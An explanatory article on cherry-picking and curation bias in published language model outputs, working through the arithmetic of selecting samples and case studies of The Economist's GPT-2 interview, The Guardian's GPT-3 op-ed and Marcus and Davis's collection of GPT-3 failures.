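# Cherry-picking and curation bias in published language model outputs

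## How a model's raw output becomes a published sample

Cherry-picking means publishing the language model outputs that somebody liked and leaving out the rest. Curation bias is the mistaken picture of the model that readers form as a result. A language model is a computer program that produces text, and it can produce a new text each time someone runs the same request. People who use a chatbot see its everyday answers for themselves, but showpieces, such as a newspaper column or a book of machine-written poems, reach readers only after a person has chosen them. Readers can then be quite wrong about what a model usually produces, even if they are right about what it is able to produce.

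### One word at a time

A language model generates text one token at a time. A token can be a whole word or a fragment of one, and Anthropic's *Glossary* puts a token at roughly 3.5 English characters for the company's Claude models. At each step, the model takes in all the text so far and computes the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next. In an explainer on GPT-3, the model OpenAI released in 2020, RMIT University in Melbourne gives the example that "time" is much more likely than "do" to follow "out of". The program then picks a token, adds it to the text and repeats the calculation.

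The picking is usually random, weighted by the probabilities. Take an invented example. Ines edits a small literary newsletter, and she types this opening into a model:

> The night ferry was late again, and the woman at the ticket window

Suppose "said" gets a probability of 20%, "was" gets 10%, "told" gets 4%, and thousands of other words share the rest. If Ines runs the opening 25 times, "told" will come up about once. When it does, the story needs a listener who might not have appeared otherwise, and the model chooses every later word based on text that includes that listener. Two runs that differ by one early word can therefore end as different stories. Each finished text is a *sample*, meaning one text drawn from a model for a given prompt (the text the user supplied).

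*Temperature* controls how often the program draws less likely words. *Reliability Under Randomness* (2026) explains that at temperature 1 the program uses the model's probabilities unchanged. At temperature 0 it always takes the most likely word, so the same prompt should give the same text each time, and Ines would get "said" on every run. Settings in between favor the likely words without excluding the others. At temperature 1 the program still occasionally draws a very unlikely word that derails the text, so many programs exclude the least likely words before drawing.

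Arram Sabeti, an early user of GPT-3, gives the probabilities behind one of its answers in *GPT-3*, a 2020 post on his blog, arr.am. His prompt instructed the model to answer nonsense questions with "yo be real", and he then asked how many bonks are in a quoit. The most likely first word was "yo", at 35.91%, followed by "A", at 17.50%. At temperature 0, the output was "yo be real". When Sabeti typed in the "A" himself, the model completed the sentence with the claim that a quoit has two bonks.

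Users cannot always adjust the temperature. According to Anthropic's *Migration guide*, Claude Opus 4.7 and Claude Opus 5 reject any request that changes it from its default.

### Base models and assistants

Ines is using a *base model*, a language model trained only to continue text. As *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) describes, the model receives the beginning of a document, such as a book, a news article, a piece of code or a forum thread, and learns to predict what follows. To make an assistant, developers train the base model further on dialogues between a user and an "Assistant" character, reinforcing the replies they judge helpful and accurate.

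Base models and assistants need different prompts. *AI Brown and AI Koditex* (2025) used both to produce machine-written counterparts to existing collections of English and Czech texts. The base models received only the opening of each text, while the assistants also needed an explicit instruction to continue in the same manner and style. A base model that receives a question may answer it or may add more questions, since many documents that begin with a question are exam papers.

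A base model continues the document it is given, so it adopts that document's tone and subject. OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019) called GPT-2, the predecessor of GPT-3, "chameleon-like" for this reason. Sabeti ran a small test of this effect on arr.am. He kept the same made-up title and author and changed only the line above them, which introduced an award-winning short story, a plain short story, a story its writer hoped people would enjoy, or a story from a fan fiction site. He printed five results for each. In one "award winning" story, a crowd gathered to see a ship "like pilgrims at an altar". In one fan fiction story, children ran home to tell their parents what they had dug up, and the fan fiction group had more spelling and grammar mistakes. The sample was small, and Sabeti knew which heading had produced each story and expected the result, but it is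 the result one would predict from a program that continues documents.

*The Grounding Gap* (2026) measured the same effect by having models list properties of abstract concepts after seeing worked examples. When the researchers chose two of the examples to emphasize one kind of property, the base models' answers shifted towards that kind by about 6 to 8 percentage points, and the assistants' answers shifted by 3 to 4.

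Repeated draws from an assistant also tend to resemble each other more than those from a base model. Liu (2026), in *The Alignment Tax*, drew ten answers to each of a set of factual questions from two versions of the model Qwen3-14B. All ten counted as the same answer on 1% of questions for the base version and on 28.5% for the assistant. The effect depends heavily on the model. For the assistant version of Mistral-7B, all ten answers matched on just 1% of questions. *Artificial Hivemind* (2025) reports that 50 responses to the same open-ended prompt typically had an average similarity above 0.8, compared with 0.1 to 0.2 for randomly paired responses.

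Later training doesn't explain all of this. Fortier, Chen and West (2026), in *Is Convergence Inevitable?*, found that certain prompts make a base model's outputs cluster much as an assistant's do, without any further training. But given a plain story opening like Ines's, a base model will generally produce a wide range of texts. The more the texts vary, the further her favorite can be from a typical one.

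### From prompt to reader

A person can influence what readers see at seven stages: writing the prompt, setting the sampling parameters, keeping or discarding samples, choosing which branches to continue, editing, publishing, and quoting. *Curation* covers every human choice between the raw output and the published text, including selecting, cutting, splicing and reordering. The first two stages happen before there is any output, so they aren't curation, but they affect what the curator has to work with.

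Ines's original prompt was "Night ferry, departures:", and the model produced a timetable. She then rewrote the prompt as the opening of a story. The new prompt included the night, the delay and the woman behind the glass, so a reader who admires the mood of the piece may credit the model with something Ines put there. She also raised the temperature to 1, because at lower settings the model kept writing the same weary, apologizing clerk.

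Then she runs the prompt twelve times. Eight of the samples go on about the delay and the weather. Three drift into complaints about refunds. In the last one, the woman at the ticket window

> told me there had never been a ferry, only the sentence in which it was late.

Ines keeps that one. Her *selection rule*, the standard by which she keeps some samples and drops others, is roughly "surprise me". The *denominator*, the number of samples she chose from, is twelve. She doesn't write down either one. Even someone who tries hard not to select usually applies some rule. Sabeti presented his stories on arr.am as the first five results for each heading, with no cherry-picking, but he dropped 4 of 24 outputs because they were not stories (he mentions a copyright notice as one example). He told his readers this, so they can allow for it.

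Ines wants to turn one strange sentence into a story, so she has the model generate four continuations of it, picks the strangest, and repeats the step from there until she has added three passages. This is *branch selection*, and the writing tool Loom was made to make it easy. Each passage she keeps also becomes part of the prompt for the next step, and a base model takes up the tone of its prompt. By the third round, the model is continuing a text about a ferry that exists only in a sentence, so even an ordinary continuation will probably be eerie. A reader sees a model keep to a peculiar theme for four passages and can't tell how much of that persistence came from Ines.

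She edits lightly, cutting a line about a vending machine and moving the best sentence to the end. Others go further. For one comic dialogue on arr.am, Sabeti reran lines until he got ones he found funny, and he occasionally saved a good line that didn't fit and put it back in later. RMIT recounts that The Guardian's editors combined pieces of eight GPT-3 outputs into one op-ed.

Publishing is also a choice, though it is easy to overlook. If all twelve samples had been about refunds, the newsletter would have run something else that week, and no reader would have learned about the experiment. Ines prints the story with a true note that she generated the text with a base model, but she doesn't mention that she threw away 20 of the 24 passages she generated.

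A subscriber then photographs the sentence about the ferry that never existed and posts it with the caption "someone asked an AI about a ferry". People share it because it is unsettling, and nobody shares the part about the weather. The people sharing it have never used the model and don't mean to deceive anyone, but they are selecting from its output again, according to their own taste, and the post no longer includes the prompt or Ines's note.

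### Existence claims and frequency claims

An *existence claim* is the claim that a model can produce a certain kind of text. A *frequency claim* is the claim that it does so often, or typically, under stated conditions. The ferry sentence supports an existence claim very well, because a base model given an ordinary opening about a late boat produced a line in which the story comments on its own unreality. One genuine sample is enough, and the eleven dull ones don't count against it. Failures are much weaker evidence that a model can't produce a kind of text. Sabeti argues on arr.am that a failed attempt shows only that the prompt didn't work, since a slightly different prompt may get a far better result.

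The sentence alone is almost no evidence of how often the model writes this way. Ines could give a rough estimate, since it turned up once in twelve runs of that prompt at temperature 1. Someone who sees only the photograph cannot tell whether the model writes this way half the time or once in ten thousand tries.

The published sample lacks a count like the one Fortier and colleagues made. They trained a small model to follow instructions and asked it for 100 metaphors about each of several topics. In one version of the experiment, 48% of the metaphors about time described it as a river, while the most common image for hope, a window, appeared in only 13% of the metaphors about hope. A reader who saw one river metaphor and one window metaphor could not tell that the river was nearly four times as common.

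Curation can also weaken a claim that a model can produce something. Ines moved the last line into place herself, so the published story is no evidence that the model can end a story well. Such a claim can also mean very little, because sampling at temperature 1 leaves some small probability on nearly every word, which makes almost any text possible in principle. The claim becomes interesting when the output appears within a number of tries that a person might actually make, so the number of samples drawn matters here too.

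It was fair for Ines to select passages for a story. Photographers print a few frames from a roll, poets throw away drafts, and anthology readers know that the contributors also wrote bad lines. Her subscribers wanted a good story about a ferry and they got one. The bias begins when a reader treats the story as evidence of typical output and concludes, say, that language models left to themselves brood on whether they are real. To guard against this, Ines could add to her note that she picked the story's four passages from 24 for their strangeness.

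## The arithmetic of selection

### Finding one text among many

Suppose a share p of a model's outputs, for one prompt and one group of settings, has some feature. A single output lacks it with probability 1 − p. Separate runs don't affect each other, so n outputs all lack it with probability (1 − p)ⁿ, and at least one has it with probability

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If a feature appears in an output with probability p = 1%, someone who runs the prompt 12 times has an 11% chance of getting at least one output with that feature. The chance rises to 63% with 100 runs and 95% with 300. For any small p, about 1/p runs give a 63% chance and about 3/p runs give 95%.

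Ines, the newsletter editor, ran her prompt only twelve times, so she was unlikely to get any particular feature that appears in 1% of outputs. But her rule was "surprise me", and many different texts would have met it. If twenty kinds of oddity each appear in 1% of outputs, and never two together, then 20% of outputs are odd, and the chance of at least one odd text in twelve is 93%. Ines hadn't planned to look for a ferry that exists only in a sentence, and that particular oddity was unlikely to appear, but she was very likely to find something to print.

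The formula also implies that the chance of at least one hit in n tries is never more than n times p, so picking one text out of n can raise a feature's share among published texts at most n-fold.

### How much a choice adds

A bit is the information needed to settle a choice between two equally likely options. Picking one of n texts supplies at most log₂ n bits, so Ines supplied at most 3.6 bits by choosing among twelve stories. The word "told" in her opening about the ticket window had a probability of 4%, so dictating that one word would have supplied more information, 4.6 bits.

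*Probe with Participation Trophies* (Mao, Yu and colleagues, 2026) proves the log₂ n limit in a study of models trained with coin-toss rewards. Such rewards carry no information about which answers are right, but choosing the best run to report adds some. The paper cautions that the limit on bits does not limit improvement, because one bit can be enough to distinguish a perfect candidate from a poor one. In one experiment, the researchers took a model that solved 13.5% of a set of arithmetic problems and trained it sixteen times on the same responses, with fresh random rewards each time. The average gain was 4.5 percentage points, but the best run ended at 80%. Identifying that run takes at most four bits, yet a reader who saw only that run would badly misjudge the method.

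Researchers usually use the *Kullback–Leibler divergence* to measure how far selected texts depart from the model's ordinary output. For each selected text, they divide its probability under selection by its probability under the model alone, take the natural logarithm, and average the results. The unit is the nat, about 1.44 bits. A divergence of zero means that selection did not change the distribution of texts.

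In *best-of-n sampling*, a program draws n outputs, scores each one and keeps the highest. Ines did the same by hand, with her own taste as the score. Let u be the share of the model's outputs that score below a given text. For a single random draw, every value of u between 0 and 1 is equally likely. The best of n draws falls below u only if all n do, which has probability uⁿ, so its probability density at u is n·uⁿ⁻¹. That density is also the factor by which selection changes a text's chance of appearing. The average of its logarithm over the selected texts is

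ln n − (n − 1)/n nats

For n = 12, this is 1.57 nats, or 2.3 bits. Selection makes a ferry story at the very top of Ines's ranking twelve times as likely to appear, and one that beats 90% of the model's outputs 3.8 times as likely. Stories below roughly the 80th percentile become less likely to appear, and the median story becomes about 170 times less likely.

The derivation assumes that no two texts get the same score. Many papers quoted the formula as exact until *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) proved that it is in general only an upper bound. Its simplest counterexample is a model with two equally likely outputs, one of which the scorer prefers. Once the preferred output is drawn, further draws change nothing, so the divergence never exceeds ln 2, or 0.69 nats, while the formula grows without limit as the number of draws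 increases. *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (Mroueh, 2024) proves the bound under weaker assumptions and gives conditions under which it is exact: each output has its own score, there are infinitely many possible outputs, and the scores follow a continuous, strictly increasing distribution. The bound remains in use; *The Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment with Memory* (2026), for example, applies it to sources whose later symbols depend on earlier ones.

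The formula works well when the curator ranks long texts on a fine scale, because the model is unlikely to produce the same text twice in n draws. It overstates the divergence when the curator only checks whether a text has a certain feature. In that case, the divergence levels off at ln(1/p), where p is the share of the model's outputs that have the feature. For a feature found in 1% of outputs, the limit is 4.6 nats.

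Many curators don't fix n in advance but redraw until an output satisfies them, as Arram Sabeti did with the lines of his comic dialogue. Beirami and colleagues also analyze this case. If a share w of outputs would satisfy the curator, the search takes 1/w draws on average, and the divergence is ln(1/w). The satisfying outputs keep their relative odds, so the published text is a fair draw from among them. Readers can't tell from that text whether w was one half or one in ten thousand.

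### Choosing at every step

Ines also selected as she went. She picked one opening passage out of twelve, then one continuation out of four, three times over. She generated 24 passages, but her choices could have gone 12 × 4 × 4 × 4 = 768 different ways. Picking at random at each step, which is the same as not selecting at all, would match all her choices once in 768 tries on average. Her procedure can therefore raise the share of stories with a given feature by a factor of up to 768. If she had used the same 24 passages to make six complete stories and kept the best, the maximum factor would have been six.

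Beirami and colleagues prove that when a program picks the best of n at every block of text, the divergence is at most the bound for one choice times the expected number of blocks. They add that selecting block by block generally reaches similar results with an n about ten times smaller.

Conversely, if Ines's procedure always ends in an eerie story, the model must produce one unaided at least once in 768 runs on average. *Priced Guidance* (Wen, Ma and Liang, 2026) generalizes this into a theorem and uses it to test whether models can come up with research ideas. The model generates multiple-choice questions and assigns a probability to each possible answer. A guide who knows the idea in a real paper picks the answers, and an answer with probability p counts as −log₂ p bits of guidance. If the choices total K bits and the result matches the paper's idea, the unguided model reaches that idea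 with probability at least 2⁻ᴷ. In an illustrative example, the target is ResNet, a well-known design for image recognition. The model gives "computer vision" a probability of 30%, so that answer counts as 1.74 bits, and the three answers chosen total 7.38 bits. The unguided model would therefore find the idea at least once in about 170 attempts on average.

Guiding a model to a real idea takes many more bits. Wen and colleagues tested five models on 87 recent deep learning papers, and the lowest median was 69.9 bits, for Fable 5.1. For a paper at that median, the theorem guarantees only about a one in 10²¹ chance that the model reaches the idea unaided. The true chance may be far higher, because the model could reach the idea by other routes, but a successful guided run doesn't show that it is. A text that took many small choices can therefore support an existence claim in the strict sense,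 even if the guaranteed rate is too low for anyone ever to see the text appear unaided.

These ceilings tell how much branch selection could do at most. How much it does depends on whether a motif, once it has appeared, tends to come back. Base models continue the document they have, so it often will. In an invented example, a passage carries some motif with probability 5% if the passage before it didn't, and with probability 40% if the passage before it did. Let s be the motif's share in a long text that nobody selects from. Then

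s = 0.05 × (1 − s) + 0.40 × s

which gives s = 0.05/0.65, or about 8%.

Suppose an editor now generates five branches at each step and picks one with the motif whenever there is one. After a passage without the motif, the probability that at least one of the five branches has it is 1 − 0.95⁵, or 23%. After a passage with the motif, the probability is 1 − 0.60⁵, or 92%. With these two probabilities, the same equation gives about 74% as the share of passages with the motif.

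| | No selection | Motif chosen from five branches |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of the motif after a passage without it | 5% | 23% |
| Chance of the motif after a passage with it | 40% | 92% |
| Average length of an unbroken run of motif passages | 1.7 passages | 13 passages |
| Share of all passages with the motif | 8% | 74% |

If the passages were independent and each had an 8% chance of containing the motif, choosing from five would raise the share only to about 33%. The rest of the rise occurs because each chosen passage with the motif makes it more likely in all five of the next branches. The run length may mislead a reader even more than the share does. Thirteen passages in a row on one theme suggest that the model is fixated on it, but without selection the model would usually have dropped the theme after one or two.

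If the editor follows her preference in only half of the rounds, chosen at random, and picks blindly in the others, the motif's share is still about 29%. An editor who dislikes the motif and avoids it whenever she can will almost never have to print it, because after a passage without it, all five branches contain it only about once in three million steps. Two editors with opposite tastes could publish long texts so different that readers would hardly believe the same model had written both from the same opening.

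### What a chosen sample is evidence of

A reader of Ines's newsletter might wonder whether 1% or 50% of the model's ferry stories cast doubt on their own reality, and at first consider the two rates equally likely. Under Bayes' rule, the reader multiplies those even odds by the probability of the published sample if the rate is 50%, divided by its probability if the rate is 1%. For a random sample, that ratio is 50, which is strong evidence for the higher rate. If Ines prints a story with the motif whenever she has one, and some other story when she doesn't, the ratio depends on how many stories she chose from.

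| Samples the editor chose from | Chance that the printed one has the motif, if the rate is 1% | The same, if the rate is 50% | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 50% | 50 |
| 12 | 11% | over 99.9% | 8.8 |
| 100 | 63% | almost 100% | 1.6 |
| 300 | 95% | almost 100% | 1.05 |

At 300 samples, the printed story is nearly as likely under the low rate as under the high one, so it should barely change the reader's opinion. Readers seldom know how many samples were drawn, so they have to average over the possibilities. Giving each of the four rows equal weight produces a likelihood ratio of about 2. That moves even odds to roughly two to one, whereas a random sample would have moved them to fifty to one.

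Even that is probably too generous for much of what circulates online. An editor who redraws until the motif appears will print it as long as its rate isn't zero, so the ratio is exactly 1. The same is true for a reader who sees only reposts. If thousands of people run similar prompts and only the strange results get reposted, the relevant n is the total number of runs, which nobody knows.

The selection rule matters as much as the number of samples. If Ines had picked her story for being the shortest, and short stories were no more likely than long ones to have the motif, her choice would count as a random draw and the ratio would stay at 50. If she had found the motif tiresome and printed a story with it only because all twelve samples had it, the evidence for a high rate would be overwhelming. Twelve out of twelve has a probability of about one in 4,000 at a rate of 50%, and one in 10²⁴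 at a rate of 1%. So readers have reason to ask what the curator was hoping to find, even when the number of samples is unknown.

### What the count recovers

A full count removes most of this trouble. Ines's motif turned up in one of twelve runs, or 8%. With so few runs, the 95% confidence interval is wide, from about 0.2% to 38%. If she had found it in 100 of 1,200 runs, the interval would be about 7% to 10%.

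A search that finds nothing is still informative if somebody reports it. Suppose the motif appears in none of 300 samples. If its true rate were p, the chance of that result would be (1 − p)³⁰⁰, which falls to 5% when p is just under 1%. Any higher rate would make the result even less likely, so the rate is probably below 1%. In general, zero hits in n samples puts the upper limit at about 3/n. This approximation is rough for small n. If Ines had not seen the motif in any of her twelve runs, she could only have concluded that its rate was below about 22%, while 3/n gives 25%. The limit applies to the prompt and settings she used, and it assumes that she counted every sample.

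A reader who knows the total number of outputs, but not how many had the feature, can infer much less about its rate. Suppose an editor reports the total and prints one text with the feature. By the same 5% standard, the reader can rule out only rates at which even one such text would be unlikely. For The Guardian's op-ed, which drew on eight outputs, these are rates below about 0.6%. For a single poem picked from the 10,000 behind the poetry book *I Am Code*, they are rates below about five in a million, so the poem's appearance is compatible with almost any rate of practical interest.

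Counts can also show how much models have improved, which readers can't work out from selected samples alone. Gwern Branwen, an essayist who published large collections of machine-written poetry, had to read about 50 to 100 GPT-2 poems to find one worth showing. With GPT-3 and a well-tuned prompt, Branwen estimated that it took about five, perhaps three. On those figures, the rate of good poems had risen at least tenfold.

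### Bad prompts and hidden abilities

Branwen also makes the best-known argument that worries about cherry-picking are misplaced. Selection might raise the share of good samples from one in a hundred to all of those published. A bad prompt or bad settings can distort results far more in the opposite direction, making a model that would succeed every time succeed only once in billions of tries. Branwen adds that a model's critics are even keener to share its failures than its admirers are to share its successes.

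Picking from n complete samples can raise the share of any kind of output at most n-fold, and hardly anyone reads more than a few thousand samples. A prompt has no such limit because it changes the probabilities themselves. Changing the temperature alone can also exceed this limit. Suppose a model gives 51% to a first word that leads to a wrong answer and 49% to one that leads to the right answer. At temperature 0, the program takes the more likely word and is wrong on every run. At temperature 1, it is right on 49% of runs, and twelve runs will almost certainly include a right answer.

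Mao and colleagues give recent evidence that models with the same low score can differ greatly in what they are able to learn. Two versions of the open model OLMo, saved at different points in its training, both solved 3.5% of a set of arithmetic problems. After the same further training, which rewarded correct answers, the best run from one version reached 8.5% and the best run from the other reached 55%. Unlike a better prompt, further training changes the model, so this evidence supports Branwen's general point more than the specific claim about prompts.

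The argument is therefore sound as a defence of existence claims. A tester who tries a single prompt at temperature 0 learns very little about what the model can't do.

It does much less for frequency claims. A frequency claim always refers to stated conditions. If a prompt yields good poems once in a billion tries, that is the correct rate for that prompt, but it would be a mistake to present it as the rate for other prompts. If most people type the clumsy prompt, they will get good poems at that prompt's rate, however well the model performs for an expert.

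If a prompt's wording can lower the chance of a good answer from certain to one in billions, it can presumably also raise the chance of a rare motif, and by much more than picking among finished samples could. Ines's rewritten prompt supplied much of her story's mood, so a reader who wants to know how often the model writes eerie ferry stories needs her prompt at least as much as the number twelve.

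Looking for a good prompt is also a kind of selection. If Ines had tried forty openings, run each one twelve times and printed the best story from the best opening, she would have chosen from 480 samples. Describing the story as "one of twelve" would be accurate for the final prompt but would leave out the other 468 samples.

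## Newspaper showcases of GPT-2 and GPT-3

The Economist and The Guardian disclosed how many outputs they had chosen from when they printed text by GPT-2 and GPT-3, but critics still accused both of misleading the public. In the same period, two critics of GPT-3 selected prompts in a way that favored failures. They dropped prompts that a related program had answered well and published GPT-3's responses to the rest. Newer models replaced GPT-2 and GPT-3 years ago, so these cases are evidence of how people report on language models rather than of what models can do today.

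### The Economist's interview with GPT-2

In December 2019, The Economist published an interview with GPT-2 in *The World in 2020*, its annual issue about the year ahead. Tom Standage, who wrote the piece, asked the model about the big themes of 2020. When he asked which technologies were worth watching, the reply began by calling it "hard to narrow down the list" and then named artificial intelligence as the most important. Standage promised readers "some of its (unedited) answers" in his introduction.

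Standage described his method in a Medium post linked at the bottom of the interview. He generated five responses to each question and printed the one he found "most coherent, interesting or amusing". Typing in the bare questions had not produced very relevant answers, which suggests that he also had to work on the prompts. He rated the model no better at prediction than a Magic 8-Ball, a fortune-telling toy.

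In Mind Matters' *Did the Economist Really “Interview” an AI?* (2020), Brendan Dixon, a software architect who had followed the link, objected to the word "unedited". Standage defended it by saying that he did not "tinker with the text" of the answers he picked. Dixon credited him with explaining the procedure but called the interview dishonest, because readers take an unedited interview to be a plain record of a conversation.

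Standage was right that the wording was unedited, so each printed answer shows something GPT-2 could produce within five tries. But "unedited" also suggests that nobody selected the answers. A journalist who asked a politician the same question five times and printed only the funniest reply would have trouble calling the interview unedited. OpenAI was clearer about selection when it announced GPT-2 earlier that year, introducing its examples as "select samples".

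The psychologist and AI entrepreneur Gary Marcus, a longtime critic of such models, went further in The Gradient's *GPT-2 and the Nature of Intelligence*. He pointed out that for every answer The Economist printed, there were four less coherent or less funny ones that it didn't print, and he concluded that the coherence came from the reporter, not the model. In his own tests, he gave GPT-2 the same short text about a man from Delphi, in Greece, several times and let it name the language the man most likely speaks. The answers included Greek, Latin and Coptic Arabic, so someone choosing which to publish could make the model look well informed or hopeless.

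Still, the claim that the reporter supplied the coherence is too strong, because Standage could pick a coherent answer only if GPT-2 had written one, and he had just five to pick from per question. Suppose the interview had ten questions, each with a sensible answer. If fewer than about 24% of GPT-2's answers had been sensible, he would have had less than a 5% chance of finding one for all ten questions. This makes the selected sample fairly informative, but only if he printed an answer to every question he asked. He promised only "some" of the answers, so he may have dropped whole questions, and the true rate could then have been much lower.

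The magazine did not explain how the answers were selected. The linked page gave the number of tries and the selection rule but did not show the other four answers, which could have been nearly as good as the printed ones or gibberish.

### The Guardian's op-ed

The following year, Amana Fontanella-Khan, the opinion editor of Guardian US, read a bedtime story written by an AI and decided to commission a column from one. Tobitt (2020) reports in *Guardian opinion editor was ‘blown away’ by AI-written comment piece*, an article for the trade publication Press Gazette, that she worked with Liam Porr, a computer science student at the University of California, Berkeley, who had access to GPT-3. Porr had already used the model to write a fake blog post that reached the most-read spot on the technology site Hacker News.

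Their prompt began with an instruction to write a short op-ed of around 500 words in simple, concise language, with the direction "Focus on why humans have nothing to fear from AI." It also included an opening for the model to continue. In this opening, the narrator says it is an artificial intelligence, not a human, acknowledges that many people see it as a threat, and cites Stephen Hawking's warning that AI could end the human race. The narrator then promises to reassure readers: "Artificial Intelligence will not destroy humans. Believe me."

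Porr ran the prompt eight times because the quality of GPT-3's writing varied. Fontanella-Khan combined the parts she found "most thought-provoking" into one article of a little over 1,100 words. If each of the eight essays was the requested length, they totaled about 4,000 words, and she discarded nearly three quarters of the text.

The Guardian published the result on September 8, 2020, under the headline "A robot wrote this entire article. Are you scared yet, human?" TechTalks' *The Guardian's GPT-3-written article misleads readers about AI. Here's why* (2020) quotes at length the editor's note at the end of the article, which disclosed the eight outputs. The editors wrote that they could have run any one of the essays whole but chose to "pick the best parts of each" to capture the model's different styles and registers. They also cut lines and paragraphs and changed the order in places,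 which they called "no different to editing a human op-ed". They added, "Overall, it took less time to edit than many human op-eds." People shared the Guardian article more than 46,000 times within three days.

The criticism began the same day. The Next Web's *The Guardian’s GPT-3-generated article is everything wrong with AI media hype* (2020) criticized the newspaper for neither showing its edits nor publishing the eight originals in full, so nobody could judge whether GPT-3 or the editors deserved most of the credit. The writer suspected that the editors had cut a lot of incomprehensible text. Martin Robbins, a science writer, compared the method to pasting together lines from spam emails and claiming that the spammers had written Hamlet. Daniel Leufer, a fellow at Mozilla, wanted to read the eight essays and thought that splicing them only misinformed people who would not read the fine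 print.

Charlie Beckett, who headed a project on journalism and AI at the London School of Economics, told Tobitt that the op-ed was a reasonable piece of journalism and a good example of text generation under human control. But he too would have liked to see the raw material, and he found it odd that readers learned only at the end that people had written the prompts and edited the result.

Fontanella-Khan answered that she wanted readers to see the model's range. GPT-3's essays were cheeky in some places and earnest in others, and they contained several lines of argument. A single essay would have left most of that out, and printing all eight "would have seemed like just too much". She edited GPT-3's writing as she would a human contributor's, by pulling out the best and most interesting arguments. She considered the published piece "representative of what the best outputs of GPT-3 can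 be".

The comparison with a human contributor is the weak point in this reply. TechTalks objected that no publication had ever asked its writer for eight versions of an article in order to choose the best parts. People also read a human op-ed for its argument, so they hardly care how much an editor cut. The Guardian's headline presented this one as a demonstration of what a machine could write, so every cut matters. Futurism similarly accepted that editing is a normal part of journalism, but argued that a respected newsroom that talks up GPT-3 risks misleading the public about an already overhyped technology.

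The remark about editing time is also inconclusive. The Next Web suggested that the detailed introduction may have made the editors' work easier. Deleting text is also faster than rewriting it, especially when the editor doesn't need an author's approval, so an editor could discard most of a text and still finish early.

Fontanella-Khan's claim about "the best outputs" is more modest than the headline, but it isn't quite right, because none of GPT-3's eight outputs was the article that The Guardian printed. The op-ed shows only that GPT-3 could write the passages that were printed intact, and readers can't tell where those passages begin and end. This was a serious gap in 2020, because keeping a long text coherent was one of the main difficulties for such models. GPT-2 tended to drift off topic after a few sentences, while GPT-3 could often stay on topic for several paragraphs. A continuous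 1,100-word argument from GPT-3 would have been impressive, but editors can create one by splicing outputs together, even if the model never produced it.

Splicing also gives an editor far more freedom than picking a whole essay. Suppose each of the eight essays had ten paragraphs of 50 words. An editor picking one essay would have eight options, while an editor picking 22 of the 80 paragraphs would have more than 10¹⁹, even without reordering them. Many of those combinations would be unreadable or nearly identical, so the figure is a poor measure of how much the editing changed, but it suggests that readers can't judge how much choice the editor had from the number of essays alone.

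The editing could also have made GPT-3 look worse. The Next Web noticed a few logical fallacies in the op-ed. If the eight essays argued in different ways, some of the bad transitions may come from Fontanella-Khan joining two of them, and readers can't tell those from GPT-3's own mistakes.

Much of the content came from the prompt. In one passage, the narrator assures readers that it has "no desire to wipe out humans". Porr and Fontanella-Khan had assigned that position, though some people took the article as a sign of what robots think of us. Futurism remarked on how many of the talking points involved violence and gore. The supplied introduction had already raised the end of the human race, so it is unsurprising that GPT-3 stayed with the subject. Porr told Tobitt that the model has no opinion of its own, and that a prompt about liberal politics will probably produce something about high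 taxes.

The Guardian told its readers more than The Economist had, and did so on the same page as the article. Readers could learn what the prompt was, how many outputs there were and roughly what the editors had done to them, but even a careful reader couldn't tell what a typical output looked like. Fontanella-Khan had a point that eight essays were too many for an opinion page, but the newspaper could easily have linked to them.

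### Collecting GPT-3's failures

Marcus had published such a link two weeks earlier. He and Ernest Davis, a computer scientist at New York University, attacked GPT-3 in *GPT-3, Bloviator*, which MIT Technology Review published on August 22, 2020 (Marcus and Davis, 2020). The article includes six short stories about everyday situations, each with a nonsensical continuation by GPT-3. In one, somebody adds a teaspoon of grape juice to a glass of cranberry juice, can't smell it because of a cold, and drinks it. GPT-3 continued, "You are now dead." In another, a lawyer whose suit trousers are stained decides to wear a bathing suit to court, and a bailiff shows the lawyer to the courtroom.

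OpenAI had not given Marcus and Davis access to GPT-3, so a colleague, Douglas Summers-Stay, ran the tests. Marcus and Davis published all 157 results on a companion page, *Experiments testing GPT-3's ability at commonsense reasoning* (2020). Summers-Stay ran nearly every prompt twice, once at temperature 0 and once at his preferred settings, which included a temperature of 0.7. Marcus and Davis graded 71 continuations as successes, 70 as failures and 16 as flawed.

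They also warned readers that these totals were "essentially meaningless". They had designed the prompts to be difficult for the language technology of the time and tried them on AI Dungeon, a text-adventure game that used a version of GPT-3. They dropped any prompt that the game answered reasonably, and kept no record of the ones they dropped.

This is the same kind of selection that Marcus had criticized in The Economist, but in the other direction and with less disclosed to readers. Readers of Standage's post knew that four answers went unprinted for each one printed, but nobody knows how many prompts AI Dungeon answered well. The companion page covers about 80 distinct prompts, and GPT-3 succeeded on 45% of the runs. If the authors dropped only a handful of prompts, GPT-3's success rate on all the prompts they wrote was close to 45%. If they dropped nine for each one they kept, and GPT-3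 would have answered all the dropped ones correctly, the rate was about 95%.

AI Dungeon was also a poor stand-in for GPT-3 when filtering prompts. If the two had behaved identically, with no randomness, GPT-3 would have failed every remaining prompt, but it did much better. The game's maker, posting on Twitter as nickwalton00 (2020), had explained one reason on August 2. GPT-2 generated the first continuation of any custom prompt, to prevent people from using the game as a back door to GPT-3. The rest of the game used a version of GPT-3 that the company had trained further on text adventures, with certain tokens blocked. If the prompts were filtered by their first continuations, those GPT-2 could answer were removed, and the remaining list partly reflected GPT-2's weaknesses.

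Bowman (2021), in *The Dangers of Underclaiming*, explains why scores on such lists mean so little. Researchers sometimes build test sets from questions that a particular system gets wrong. If the system makes any mistakes, they can assemble a set on which it scores zero, however good it is otherwise. Similar systems will also do badly on that set, whatever their ability. Somebody could do the same to a careful person by collecting the questions on which that person disagrees with the majority answer. A score of 45% after filtering with AI Dungeon therefore depends on how closely GPT-3 resembled the game as well as on how well it reasoned.

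The authors chose the six printed examples from the failures, which added a further round of selection. For at least two of the six, the companion page also records a success on the same prompt. One prompt was about a dining table too wide for the doorway. The article printed the temperature 0 output, in which the person cuts the door in half with a table saw. At the other settings, the person takes the table apart, which the authors graded as a success. In the other prompt, a party guest stirs lemonade with a cigarette. The temperature 0 output was the good one this time, but the article printed the other, in which the text drifts to the founding of a cremation association. Readers of the magazine alone could not have known that GPT-3 had gotten either prompt right.

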